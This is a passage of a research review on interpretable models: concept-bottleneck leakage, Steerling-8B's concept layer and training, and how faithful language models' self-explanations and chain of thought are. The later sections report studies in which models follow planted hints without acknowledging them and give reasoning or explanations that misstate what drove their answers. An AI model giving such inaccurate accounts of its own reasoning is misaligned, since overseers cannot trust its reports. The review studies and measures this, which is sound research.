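A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports concepts-task leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and only 0.002 for an energy-based design. But the energy-based model predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so extra information in the concepts would not improve its predictions. An auditor also has to check that the prediction depends on the concepts at all.

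*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concepts. A model that relies on their meaning should then do no better than guessing. Label-free bottlenecks, which replace human concept labels with scores from a model trained on images and text, leaked strongly. The paper's own design, which models how concepts depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage.

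### When a correct correction makes things worse

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage can be harmless if the extra information stays separate from the part of the representation that a user edits. One way to encourage this is to train the model to predict well after someone has corrected every concept.

Users rarely correct every concept, though. Some models have hundreds, and the language model Steerling-8B has a library of about 33,000. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) therefore studied the effects of correcting only some concepts in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They trained bird classifiers with 50 named concepts and an extra channel for unnamed information, then corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, correcting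 all 50 reduced the average prediction loss. Yet in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was higher at some point than it had been before any correction.

One likely reason is that f learns to combine the concepts, including their usual errors, with the extra channel. Correcting a concept leaves the extra channel unchanged, which can create a combination inside the model that is out of distribution for f.

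Verghese and colleagues added a term that penalises any increase in loss from one more correction:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after the correction − loss before it)

This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. About half the orders still passed through a worse point, but the harm was very small. Real users might choose their corrections less randomly, which Verghese and colleagues did not test.

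### What a concept model can say about "what if"

Editing a concept shows what the model would predict if it had recognised something different, but people often ask what it would predict if the world had been different. Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim (2025) show in *From Black-box to Causal-box* that ordinary data is often not enough to answer the second question with a concept model.

Hwang and colleagues give the example of a model that rates a face as attractive if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones. A man in a photograph has both. Smiling raises the cheekbones, so if he had not smiled, the model would still rate him attractive only if his cheekbones would have been high anyway. They describe two possible worlds that produce exactly the same data, so no number of photographs could reveal which one is real. The probability that the model would still rate him attractive is 30% in one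 world and 50% in the other.

They prove a simple rule for when such a question has a single answer. A model that uses a set of features T can answer a question about changing the features W if and only if

T ⊆ W ∪ ND(W)

where ND(W) contains the features that W does not affect, directly or indirectly. A model that uses smiling and gender can answer the question about the smile. A model that also uses cheekbones cannot.

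This creates a trade-off, because adding features can improve accuracy but never increases the number of answerable questions. For any set of questions, there is one largest set of features that keeps them all answerable. Hwang and colleagues tested the rule on coloured digits with a bar above them, where the digit affects the bar and the label depends on the digit, the colour and the bar. The model that used all three features was the most accurate, but estimates of what it would predict for a different digit were poor. The model that didn't use the bar was less accurate, but the estimates of its predictions were correct.

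The trade-off depends on the question. If income affects savings, a lender whose model uses both cannot use past data to tell an applicant what a higher income alone would have done. Under the rule, the lender can answer a question that specifies both, such as "What if I had earned $5,000 more and saved $2,000 more?", if neither affects another feature in the model. To apply the rule, the lender needs to know what income affects, but not the causes of everything else. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) build more of this knowledge into the model by arranging the concepts according to real-world causes. They report that the model responds better to corrections without losing accuracy.

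### Prototype networks

A prototype network explains a prediction by pointing to similar examples. In ProtoPNet, which *This Looks Like That* introduced in 2019, the network converts each patch of an image into a list of numbers and measures its distance d from learned prototypes, which are patches of training images. It then computes

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant, and adds up the weighted similarities to score each class. These similarities are part of the calculation, but people may still misread them, because the network's measure of similarity need not match theirs. Someone who sees two birds' heads side by side may assume that the beak matters when the network is responding to colour. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that image compression too slight for people to notice can change which prototypes the network finds similar. Zheng and colleagues'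 attack, which made a 0 the closest prototype for an image of a 2, exploits the same gap. A designer could reduce it by training the distances on people's own judgements of similarity.

### Testing whether people understand

Designers, like auditors, often use brevity as a proxy for understandability. In *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, Pinto and Paquette (2025) built a network that detects students who guess or extract answers instead of working them out. One penalty, the sum of |W² − W| over the weights W, is zero only when every weight is 0 or 1, and another discourages long lists of active features. The network's filters then become short patterns of student actions, similar in form to patterns an expert had written.

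Pinto and Paquette recommend two ways to test such explanations on people. In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they say how the input would have to change to alter the output. Pinto and Paquette consider these rigorous tests of faithfulness too, but people can also predict a good model's output from their own knowledge of the task. Some participants therefore need to take the tests without the explanation, for comparison. Colin and colleagues insist that understanding "can only be measured, not inferred", but few designers measure it.

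The existing studies are not very encouraging. Ramaswamy and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations became much less useful to people beyond about 32 concepts, far fewer than the 112 in Koh and colleagues' bird model. In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues tested Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method, and networks with built-in explanations, including ProtoPNet, with nearly 1,000 people. Participants found about 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing, and built-in explanations did not solve this problem. Participants' similarity ratings also often differed from the prototype networks' scores.

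People who can predict a model's output may still miss its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Those who saw the coefficients of a model with only a few features were better at predicting its output. But seeing the coefficients made people worse at noticing and correcting large errors, apparently because of information overload. Similarly, a loan officer who can recite the bank's points system might overlook a debt entered twice.

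## Steerling-8B: a language model trained to five stated conditions

Most models with built-in explanations do one narrow job, such as grading an x-ray. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, tried the same approach on Steerling-8B, a general language model it released in February 2026. The model has eight billion parameters, or adjustable internal numbers, and *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

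*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how Steerling-8B was trained. The researchers started with five conditions and changed the training data, the model's structure and the loss to meet them. For any passage Steerling writes, a user should be able to see which words of the prompt mattered, which concepts contributed, and which training texts resemble the passage.

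### The five conditions

The conditions apply to one kind of explanation and one set of interventions at a time, such as masking a word or changing a concept's value.

- Nativeness: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
- Agreement: the explanation correctly predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out.
- Validity: training has prepared the model for that intervention.
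- Interpretation: the description that people read is true of the variable.
- Coverage: the explained variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

The formula for agreement is

|Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ

where ℓ is the model's score for a word, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Δℓ is the change that the intervention actually causes, Δℓ̂ is the change that the explanation predicts, and ξ is the permitted error.

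The first three conditions concern cause and effect, and the last two concern meaning. A model with concept leakage can meet the first three and fail the fourth, because changing a leaky concept may have exactly the predicted effect even though its name is inaccurate.

Madsen and colleagues match each change in training to the conditions that would fail without it.

| Change in training | Conditions it supports | What happens without it |
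|---|---|---|
| Concept labels on the training text | Interpretation | The variables have no agreed meaning |
| A concept layer just before the output | Nativeness, agreement | Nobody can compute what a concept contributed |
| Masked words in the training text | Validity | Removing a word creates an out-of-distribution input |
| Extra terms in the loss | Coverage, interpretation | The unexplained part takes over the prediction |

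The definition leaves the coverage threshold open. Madsen and colleagues report Steerling's coverage but set no minimum for it to reach.

### How a score divides into concepts

Steerling is a diffusion language model. It starts from a block of 64 masked positions, fills them in over many steps in any order, and then moves on to the next block. At each position, 32 layers of an ordinary transformer produce a list of 4,096 numbers, h. The concept layer divides this list into three parts:

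h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from 33,732 known concepts, which have names. The second, û, comes from 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model learns for itself. The residual, ε, is whatever remains. Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1 and a fixed direction, and it contributes the product of the two. The step from h to the word scores is linear, so every score divides in the same way:

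score = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

Suppose the model is completing "The bank refused the loan because of her" and gives the word "debt" a score of 12. The figures in this example are invented.

| Part | Activation | Effect on "debt" at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Household budgets | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Formal tone | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
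| All known concepts | | | 4.5 |
| All unknown concepts | | | 6.0 |
| Residual | | | 1.5 |
| Score | | | 12.0 |

If a user sets "consumer credit" to zero and holds everything else fixed, the score falls by exactly 3.6, so agreement is perfect for this kind of edit (ξ = 0).

The three parts add up exactly to h because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. If an engineer replaced every concept's direction with a random one, the residual would absorb the difference, the three parts would still add up to h, and the model would write the same text. The exact sum therefore cannot show that the concepts contribute to the model's output. Training has to ensure that they do. One way it does this is by randomly dropping part of the residual, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model cannot rely on it. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives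 the most relevant evidence that this worked, reporting that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks.

Madsen and colleagues kept the residual after training a smaller model without one. That model scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation from four options, compared with 36% for the same model with a residual.

Credit can also be divided among the concepts in more than one way. With 33,732 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, many different sets of activations produce the same k̂. If "consumer credit" and "mortgages" had nearly the same direction, activations of 0.9 and 0.1 would give almost the same scores as 0.1 and 0.9, and agreement would be exact in both cases. Self-explaining neural networks have the same problem with x₁x₂. In Steerling, only the concept labels give a reason to prefer one division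 over another.

The explanation also begins late in the computation. It shows that "consumer credit" added 3.6 points, but not how the preceding 32 layers identified the text as being about consumer credit. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and say their guarantee covers specified questions, not every neuron.

### Four losses and the use of true labels

During pretraining, the main stage of training, the loss has four terms with equal weights:

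L = L_LM + L_concept + L_rec + L_indep

L_LM is the ordinary task loss, which penalises wrong guesses for masked words. L_concept compares the concept activations with the labels. The labels apply to whole passages, typically around 150 tokens (words or pieces of words), so they don't show which word expresses a concept. The model therefore computes the probability that the concept appears at least once:

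1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

where k₁, k₂ and so on are the concept's activations at the masked positions in the passage. With activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64.

L_rec, the reconstruction loss, trains the unknown concepts to reproduce whatever the correct known concepts leave out of h, which shrinks the residual. L_indep, the independence loss, penalises covariance between the known and unknown parts so that they don't duplicate each other. This removes only linear overlap, because one quantity can be determined by another and still have zero covariance with it, as x² does with x when x is distributed symmetrically around zero.

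To limit leakage, the model at first computes its output from the true concept labels instead of its own activations. Because these labels are fixed, training on the task loss cannot encode extra information in them. The share of true labels starts at 100%, falls to 50% by the middle of pretraining, and reaches zero during mid-training, a shorter second stage. In a small trial, Madsen and colleagues let the share fall to zero during pretraining instead. The model's accuracy did not drop, but a score for how well the concepts' directions matched their names leveled off near 2.6 out of 5, compared with about 3.7 when the share stayed at 50%.

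This protection ends before training does. Once the model relies entirely on its own graded activations, those activations can leak information, as the scores in smaller concept bottlenecks did. Madsen and colleagues monitor four interpretability metrics, but none measures leakage as Parisini and colleagues' score does, so it is unknown how much Steerling's named concepts leak.

### Where the labels come from

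People could not label a trillion words, so other models supplied the "true" labels. Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million passages, which produced about 14 million distinct tags. The team grouped the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 that were incoherent. The language model then named the remaining clusters, and the team merged near-duplicates. A smaller model, the annotator, learned to apply the resulting concepts and labelled about 11 billion passages.

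The labels are noisy. A language model rated the annotator's choices for new passages from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.94. A 3 means the concept is moderately present, and a 2 means it is weakly present.

Madsen and colleagues recognised that a language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, so they tested the names on people. They sampled 100 concepts from across the library and listed the words that were unusually common in passages with each label. Nine participants saw only these lists, wrote a name for each and rated how clearly the words formed a single concept. Participants rated the concept recognisable in 55% of the 303 responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%.

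In the second phase, eight participants rated how well various names fitted the same word lists, without knowing where the names came from. They gave 1,025 ratings across 34 concepts.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| Concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| Neighbouring concept in a subject classification | 2.08 |
| Deliberately vague filler | 1.62 |

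In a direct comparison, the language model's name beat a participant's name with probability 0.62 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.66). The language model's advantage was smallest where the word lists were least coherent, which suggests that the names reflect something in the words. The language model had also seen a sample of the underlying tags, while the participants saw only the word lists.

The study supports the way Guide Labs names concepts, but it covers only half of the interpretation condition. The word lists come from labelled text, not from Steerling, so the participants judged whether "consumer credit" is a good name for a group of passages. This leaves untested whether Steerling's variable of that name responds only to consumer credit.

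### Performance against other models

Guide Labs pretrained Steerling on 1.2 trillion tokens and added 150 billion in mid-training. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. The six comparison models, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged 57.8% using roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation, so Steerling was about 10% behind in relative terms. It beat LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but trailed OLMo 2 7B (67.3%) and LLaDA 8B, another diffusion model (61.8%).

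The gap is wider for the versions trained to follow instructions. On a different set of six benchmarks, Steerling averaged 33.6% and the five other models averaged 45.4%, a relative difference of about 26%.

Some of Steerling's weakness came from the choice of how much training text to mask. The validity condition requires masked text, and Guide Labs gradually raised the average share of masked words from 20% to 80% during pretraining. Scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, peaked around midway through pretraining and then fell by about a quarter. In a later trial on identical data, heavy masking gave an MMLU score of 28.0%, while masking rates spread evenly from low to high gave 41.6%. Mid-training used the even spread along with more mathematics and code, and the final score was 46.4%.

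### Does the cost grow with scale?

These comparisons cannot isolate the cost of interpretability, since the models also differ in data and computation. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained pairs of smaller models with and without the concept layer. One pair of model families used diffusion and the other wrote text from left to right. They fitted a curve to the lowest loss each family reached with a given amount of computation C:

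loss = a × C^α

A more negative α means the loss falls faster as computation grows. Adding the concept layer changed α from −0.060 to −0.070 for the left-to-right models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for the diffusion models. Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability imposes a small, fixed offset rather than a penalty that grows with scale.

The offset is in the exponent, so the gap in loss changes with computation. Taken literally, the curves imply that each tenfold increase in computation improves the concept models' loss by an extra 2% to 4% relative to the ordinary models'. Madsen and colleagues don't believe this trend would continue. The concept library is the same size in every model, so it makes up about 89% of the smallest models' parameters but only 4% of Steerling's. This puts the smallest concept models at a disadvantage that shrinks in larger models. The experiments therefore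 show no sign of a growing penalty, but they don't establish the size of a constant one.

The controlled experiments also cover a narrower range of computing budgets than the "three orders of magnitude" in the paper's summary. The largest budget was about 31 times the smallest for the concept models and 17 times for the ordinary ones. Steerling used roughly 250 times as much computing as the largest small concept model, but Guide Labs trained no ordinary model of the same size on the same data, so the performance lost to the concept design at eight billion parameters is extrapolated from smaller models.

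That extrapolation somewhat underestimated Steerling's loss. The most flexible fitted curve predicted 2.61, but the actual loss was 2.72, which means the model gave the correct word about 10% less probability on average than predicted. A straight-line fit missed by 0.47.

### What the four metrics measure

Madsen and colleagues also report that models become more interpretable as they grow, based on four metrics. Two of these are training losses computed on new text, and a third closely follows another loss, so improvement partly means that training did what it was told to do. The values for Steerling are:

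| Metric | Relation to training | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Is a training loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | Is a training loss | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | Follows from the reconstruction loss | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Concept alignment, 1–5 (higher is better) | No direct loss in pretraining | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

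The concept loss is low partly because it averages over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given passage. The annotator assigned about eight concepts to each test passage, so a program that gave every concept the same tiny probability without reading the text would score about 0.0023. Guide Labs also reports a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% for Steerling's detection of known concepts in new text.

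Concept contribution is the share of a score that comes from concepts rather than the residual. In the "debt" example it is (4.5 + 6.0) / 12, or 87.5%, close to Steerling's real average. But this includes the unknown concepts, which have no names from the library. The named concepts supply only 37.5% of the score, which matters more to a reader who wants an explanation in words. The metric also ignores whether each part raises or lowers the score. If the known concepts added 20 points, the unknown ones subtracted 20 and the residual added 12, the contribution would be 40/52, or 77%, even though the concepts cancelled out and the residual supplied the whole score.

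Concept alignment is the most independent of the four measures. A language model rates how well the words that a concept's direction favours most fit the concept's name. No pretraining loss rewards this directly, yet alignment rose with scale in the small models, which is the best evidence for the claim that larger models become more interpretable. Mid-training then added a loss that rewards concepts for producing their characteristic words, so the later scores are less independent. The same language model also named the concepts and rated them, which further limits the measure's independence.

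Steerling's own values are mixed evidence for the trend. Extrapolating from computation alone, Madsen and colleagues predicted an independence loss of 2.16, and the measured loss was better, at 1.55. But it was much worse than the 0.62 predicted by their more detailed fit, which treats model size and amount of text separately and matches the small models more closely. Instruction training then raised the loss to 2.86, which means the known and unknown concepts overlapped more.

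### Prompt words and training texts

Steerling uses integrated gradients, with the mask symbol as the baseline, to find which words of the prompt mattered. This is a better baseline than a row of zeros because Steerling has learned to handle masks, as models do in masked fine-tuning. Guide Labs also masks the user's words during instruction training so that the model can still handle masked prompts afterwards.

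The model is trained on only the two ends of the path from the mask to the real word, although Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path as states the model was trained on. A point halfway between the mask and "debt" is neither a mask nor a word, so it never occurs in the training text.

Whether this matters depends on how the method moves along the path, which the published formula leaves unclear. If only one word moves and the rest of the prompt stays fixed, the small steps add up to the exact effect of masking that word, and the strange points in between matter little. If all the words move together, as is usual, the total is still right, but how it is divided among the words depends on inputs unlike anything in training. Leave-one-out scores, computed with the mask, would avoid the problem but would need one run per word.

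The third kind of explanation, a list of training texts, meets a weaker standard. Madsen and colleagues say that the list identifies texts similar to the output, not texts that caused it. A passage can resemble the output without having influenced it, and the passage that taught the model a fact may use different words. The company's announcements are less careful and imply causation. The release announcement refers to training data that "drove the output", and Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes tracing a harmful output to the documents that shaped it.

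The similarity scores depend partly on the annotator, because the search index contains passages as the annotator represents them. A small network translates Steerling's internal state into the same representation before the search. Madsen and colleagues had argued that retrieval is meaningful when the scores reflect the model's own representation, which this translation can only approximate. In a test of the index, 96.8% of searches for a passage already in it returned that passage among the top ten. This shows that the search works, but not that the results explain what Steerling wrote.

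### Steering and the independent evidence

If concepts drive Steerling's output, a user should be able to change what it writes by changing the concepts. Madsen and colleagues tested this after pretraining by strengthening 72 concepts, one at a time. A language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how clearly the concept appeared and for quality. Strengthening the concepts scored 1.07 for clarity and 0.97 for quality, while putting the concept's name and description in the prompt scored 0.91 and 1.59. About a third of the concepts never became active, however much the researchers strengthened them.

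The researchers blame a breach of their own validity condition, since pretraining had never exposed the model to this kind of intervention. They therefore included four short phases in mid-training in which they added a concept's direction and rewarded the model for responding. The concept score rose to 1.25 and the quality score to 1.06. Steering's combined score reached 1.148, close to prompting's 1.156 before mid-training.

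The concept layer's exact arithmetic does not predict these results, because Guide Labs steers by adding the concept's direction in earlier layers, and the change then passes through the opaque part of the network. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that such steering can be unpredictable in ordinary language models, where adding a single direction at different strengths steered a model towards four different tasks. Steerling's training may make steering more predictable, but users still have to test each intervention.

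In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report what appears to be the only independent test so far of Steerling's explanations or controls. They asked the model to identify patients who needed urgent care, then tried to correct its mistakes by editing concepts in the concept layer. Before any edits, Steerling caught 47 of 132 dangerous cases written by a physician and missed 85. The best edit of hazard-related concepts corrected 17 of the misses but made 25 of the correct answers wrong. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 misses and made 29 correct answers wrong, and the difference between the two interventions was not statistically significant.

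This is a poor result for a model whose main selling point is control, but the test was hard. Before any editing, Steerling flagged 35% of dangerous cases and 30% of harmless ones. It could hardly tell them apart, so there may have been little knowledge for the edits to bring out. Basu and colleagues probably used the base model, which isn't trained to follow instructions, since the instruction-trained version appeared later. They also chose concepts by how their activations differed between caught and missed cases, not by name. A user who strengthened a concept called "medical emergency" might have done better or worse.

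Nobody outside Guide Labs appears to have tested the concept contributions, the input attributions or the scaling results. The company has a commercial interest in them because it offers a platform that runs on the instruction-trained model. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes it as the first inherently interpretable AI platform. Guide Labs has released Steerling's weights, so outside researchers could check most of the claims about the finished model. To check whether the loss in performance from making the model interpretable stays small at this scale, they would have to train an ordinary eight-billion-parameter model on the same text, and pretraining Steerling took three weeks on 320 processors.

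## Training language models to explain their answers in words

When asked why it gave an answer, a language model will usually write fluent reasons. Suppose the bank's model reads an applicant's file and recommends refusing the loan because her debts are too high. This self-explanation resembles a built-in explanation, since the model produces it and the bank needs no other software. But it is only more text, and nothing ensures that it describes the computation behind the answer. The model could recommend refusal because of the applicant's address and still write about her debts. Steerling-8B's concept contributions, by contrast, help make up the score of each word it writes.

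Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call chain of thought. There is more reason to call this text a built-in explanation, because it is part of the model's input when it produces the answer. But that input also includes the original question. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that information can pass directly from the question to the answer, so the reasoning can look sensible without having affected the result. A select-then-predict model would have the same problem if its predictor could see the whole review.

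MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* distinguishes self-explanations that describe a model's behaviour, such as a tendency to agree with users, from those that describe its mechanism, such as the circuits inside the network. Most tests of self-explanations check only behaviour. That may be enough for an applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision, but an engineer repairing the network needs to know about the mechanism.

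### Planted hints

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that models often follow a hint in the question without mentioning it in their reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises later findings. Reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, but models often keep writing it long after their answer is fixed.

*CRoS* (2026) uses a careful version of the hint test. The researchers choose questions that the model answers correctly and add a hint that suggests a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint is very probably the cause. The score is the share of these switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

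Recent models can still do badly on such tests. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, studied gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, a second model that read gpt-oss-120b's reasoning detected only 12% of the cases where a hint had changed the answer.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares the reasoning of models that gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. Apart from the basis each text gave for its answer, these pairs of texts were 96% as similar as pairs that reached the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning changed significantly along with its answer. A reader would have trouble predicting the answer from most of the text. The reasoning could still have mattered, because a single changed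 step can reverse a conclusion.

### The test by prediction

Hint tests become less informative as models improve, because better models follow the hints less often. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose testing whether an explanation helps a reader predict how the model will answer related questions, as a faithful explanation should. This test does not depend on catching the model in a mistake.

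They used seven datasets of records, including patients, employees and moral dilemmas. A model reads one record, answers a yes-or-no question about it and explains its answer. The researchers then pick another record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features. An observer, which is also a language model, sees both records and the first answer and predicts the second answer, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the normalised simulatability gain:

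NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%, which is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removed. LIME's explanations are judged by a similar standard.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of records, with five observers. Explanations raised accuracy for every model by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to gains of 11% to 37%. Larger models did better within the Qwen family, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models.

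The gain varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. For the ten models whose figures the paper lists, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations misled all five observers into predicting wrongly.

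An explanation might also help just because it is sensible, regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family. The table shows the average gain for the top three models in each family.

| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
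| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The advantage is statistically clear in all five families but small. Another model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the gain, so a competent outsider could have supplied most of the information that helped the observer. If the bank had asked a different model to justify the refusal, the applicant's letter would have been nearly as useful for predicting the first model's decisions.

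Other evidence on self-knowledge is mixed. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to describe what activates a network's internal features. A model generally described its own features better than other models did, even when the others were more capable. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage when they trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter their own behaviour or the other's. With the same training data, each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did.

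### Do existing tests suit self-explanations?

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that current methods of measuring faithfulness are unsuitable for self-explanations. They focus mainly on tests that alter the input, such as removal tests, and object to three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified behind such tests.

One assumption behind tests of explanations is that models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, but a language model can give different answers and explanations when someone runs the same prompt twice. Another is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, yet deleting a comma can change a language model's answer. Removal tests also assume that each part of the input contributes independently. A language model may still classify a review as negative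 after the auditor removes every emotional word, because it can rely on what it learned in training. It may also refuse to answer when the altered text looks strange.

These are good reasons to distrust removal tests on language models, but most of them don't apply to the test by prediction. Herrewijnen and colleagues leave that test out of their discussion, explaining in a footnote that they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. The test deletes nothing, since the second record is a real one in the same format as the first. Oversensitivity to wording makes the model harder to predict both with and without the explanation. Randomness does lower the score, and Mayne and colleagues estimated by how much. Even an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have reached a gain of only 77.8%. The actual gain was 35.6%, so randomness accounts for only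 part of the shortfall.

The prediction test has a different weakness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) notes that predictability can count as a special case of faithfulness, with people or language models making the predictions. An explanation can meet this definition while naming the wrong cause. For example, it could cite the postcode when the model used the nearest branch, and the predictions would still be right if the two always change together.

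Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also ask whether self-explanations help people make better decisions and take effective action. They add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs a way to measure faithfulness.

### Training without true explanations

Developers training a model to explain itself faithfully have no true explanations to use as examples. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) substituted the word that most influenced the model's answer. They found this word with leave-one-out scores, masking each word in turn instead of deleting it.

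They used this word to build explanations in three styles. The first names the word, the second repeats the text with the word blacked out, and the third replaces the word with one that should reverse the answer. They trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of the language model Tulu-2 on about 50,000 such explanations at a time. They mixed in 10,000 of the model's original training examples so that it would not lose its other skills.

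An explanation passes their test if editing the input in line with the explanation changes the model's answer. The table gives the results for the first style, where the model names one word. The tasks are judging the sentiment of tweets, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting news by topic.

| Model and task | Explanations that passed | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|
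| 7B, tweets | 12.0% → 30.0% | 73.7% → 80.4% |
| 7B, sentence pairs | 19.9% → 45.7% | 76.0% → 68.5% |
| 7B, news | 24.8% → 19.9% | 75.0% → 53.2% |
| 13B, tweets | 14.0% → 25.5% | 71.2% → 78.8% |
| 13B, sentence pairs | 17.7% → 29.9% | 81.4% → 65.3% |
| 13B, news | 18.5% → 28.1% | 81.5% → 59.7% |

Training made the explanations more faithful by this measure in five of the six cases. Most explanations still failed after training, partly because a single word rarely determines the answer. Doi and colleagues tested 1,000 of the constructed explanations for tweets, and only about a third passed.

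In Doi and colleagues' results, accuracy on news fell by almost 22 percentage points for both models, although they write that accuracy did not drop significantly. A model that has become worse at a task may also be less confident in its answers, so removing one word could change them more easily. This might explain some of the apparent improvement in faithfulness. The larger model kept its accuracy on news when it learned either of the other two styles, so the loss is avoidable in some settings.

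The skill transferred between explanation styles. A model trained only to name the influential word also became better at blacking it out and at rewriting the text to reverse the answer. Transfer between tasks was weaker. After the 13B model learned to name influential words in tweets, its pass rate rose by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on news, but training in the other two styles transferred little to new tasks.

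Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, reward the model for mentioning a factor only when it mattered. They insert a word into a question and check whether the answer changes. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says that Jordan wants to be helpful. If adding "secretly" changes the answer to "to take credit", the explanation should mention that word. If the answer stays the same, it should not. The reward is

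r = 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion exactly when the insertion changed the answer, and 0 otherwise

In a second version, the insertion is someone's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The researchers balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the answer, so a model that always mentioned the insertion would do no better than one that never did. They measured success by the correlation between whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the model mentioned it. With balanced data and equal numbers of both kinds of error, a correlation of 0.6 means the model gets 80% of the cases right.

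Training raised the correlation for inserted words from near zero to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. The paper reports 0.66 and 0.61 for inserted opinions. It gives the same two figures for models that learned only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had mattered, so one pair may be a copying error. Those models could detect an influence but failed to mention it in their explanations.

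The training carried over to new datasets, but hardly to the other kind of insertion. The highest correlation between kinds was 0.18, for a Llama model trained on inserted words and tested on reporting the influence of opinions. The explanations became shorter, especially when they left out the insertion. Cheah and colleagues did not measure whether the models became less accurate at the tasks.

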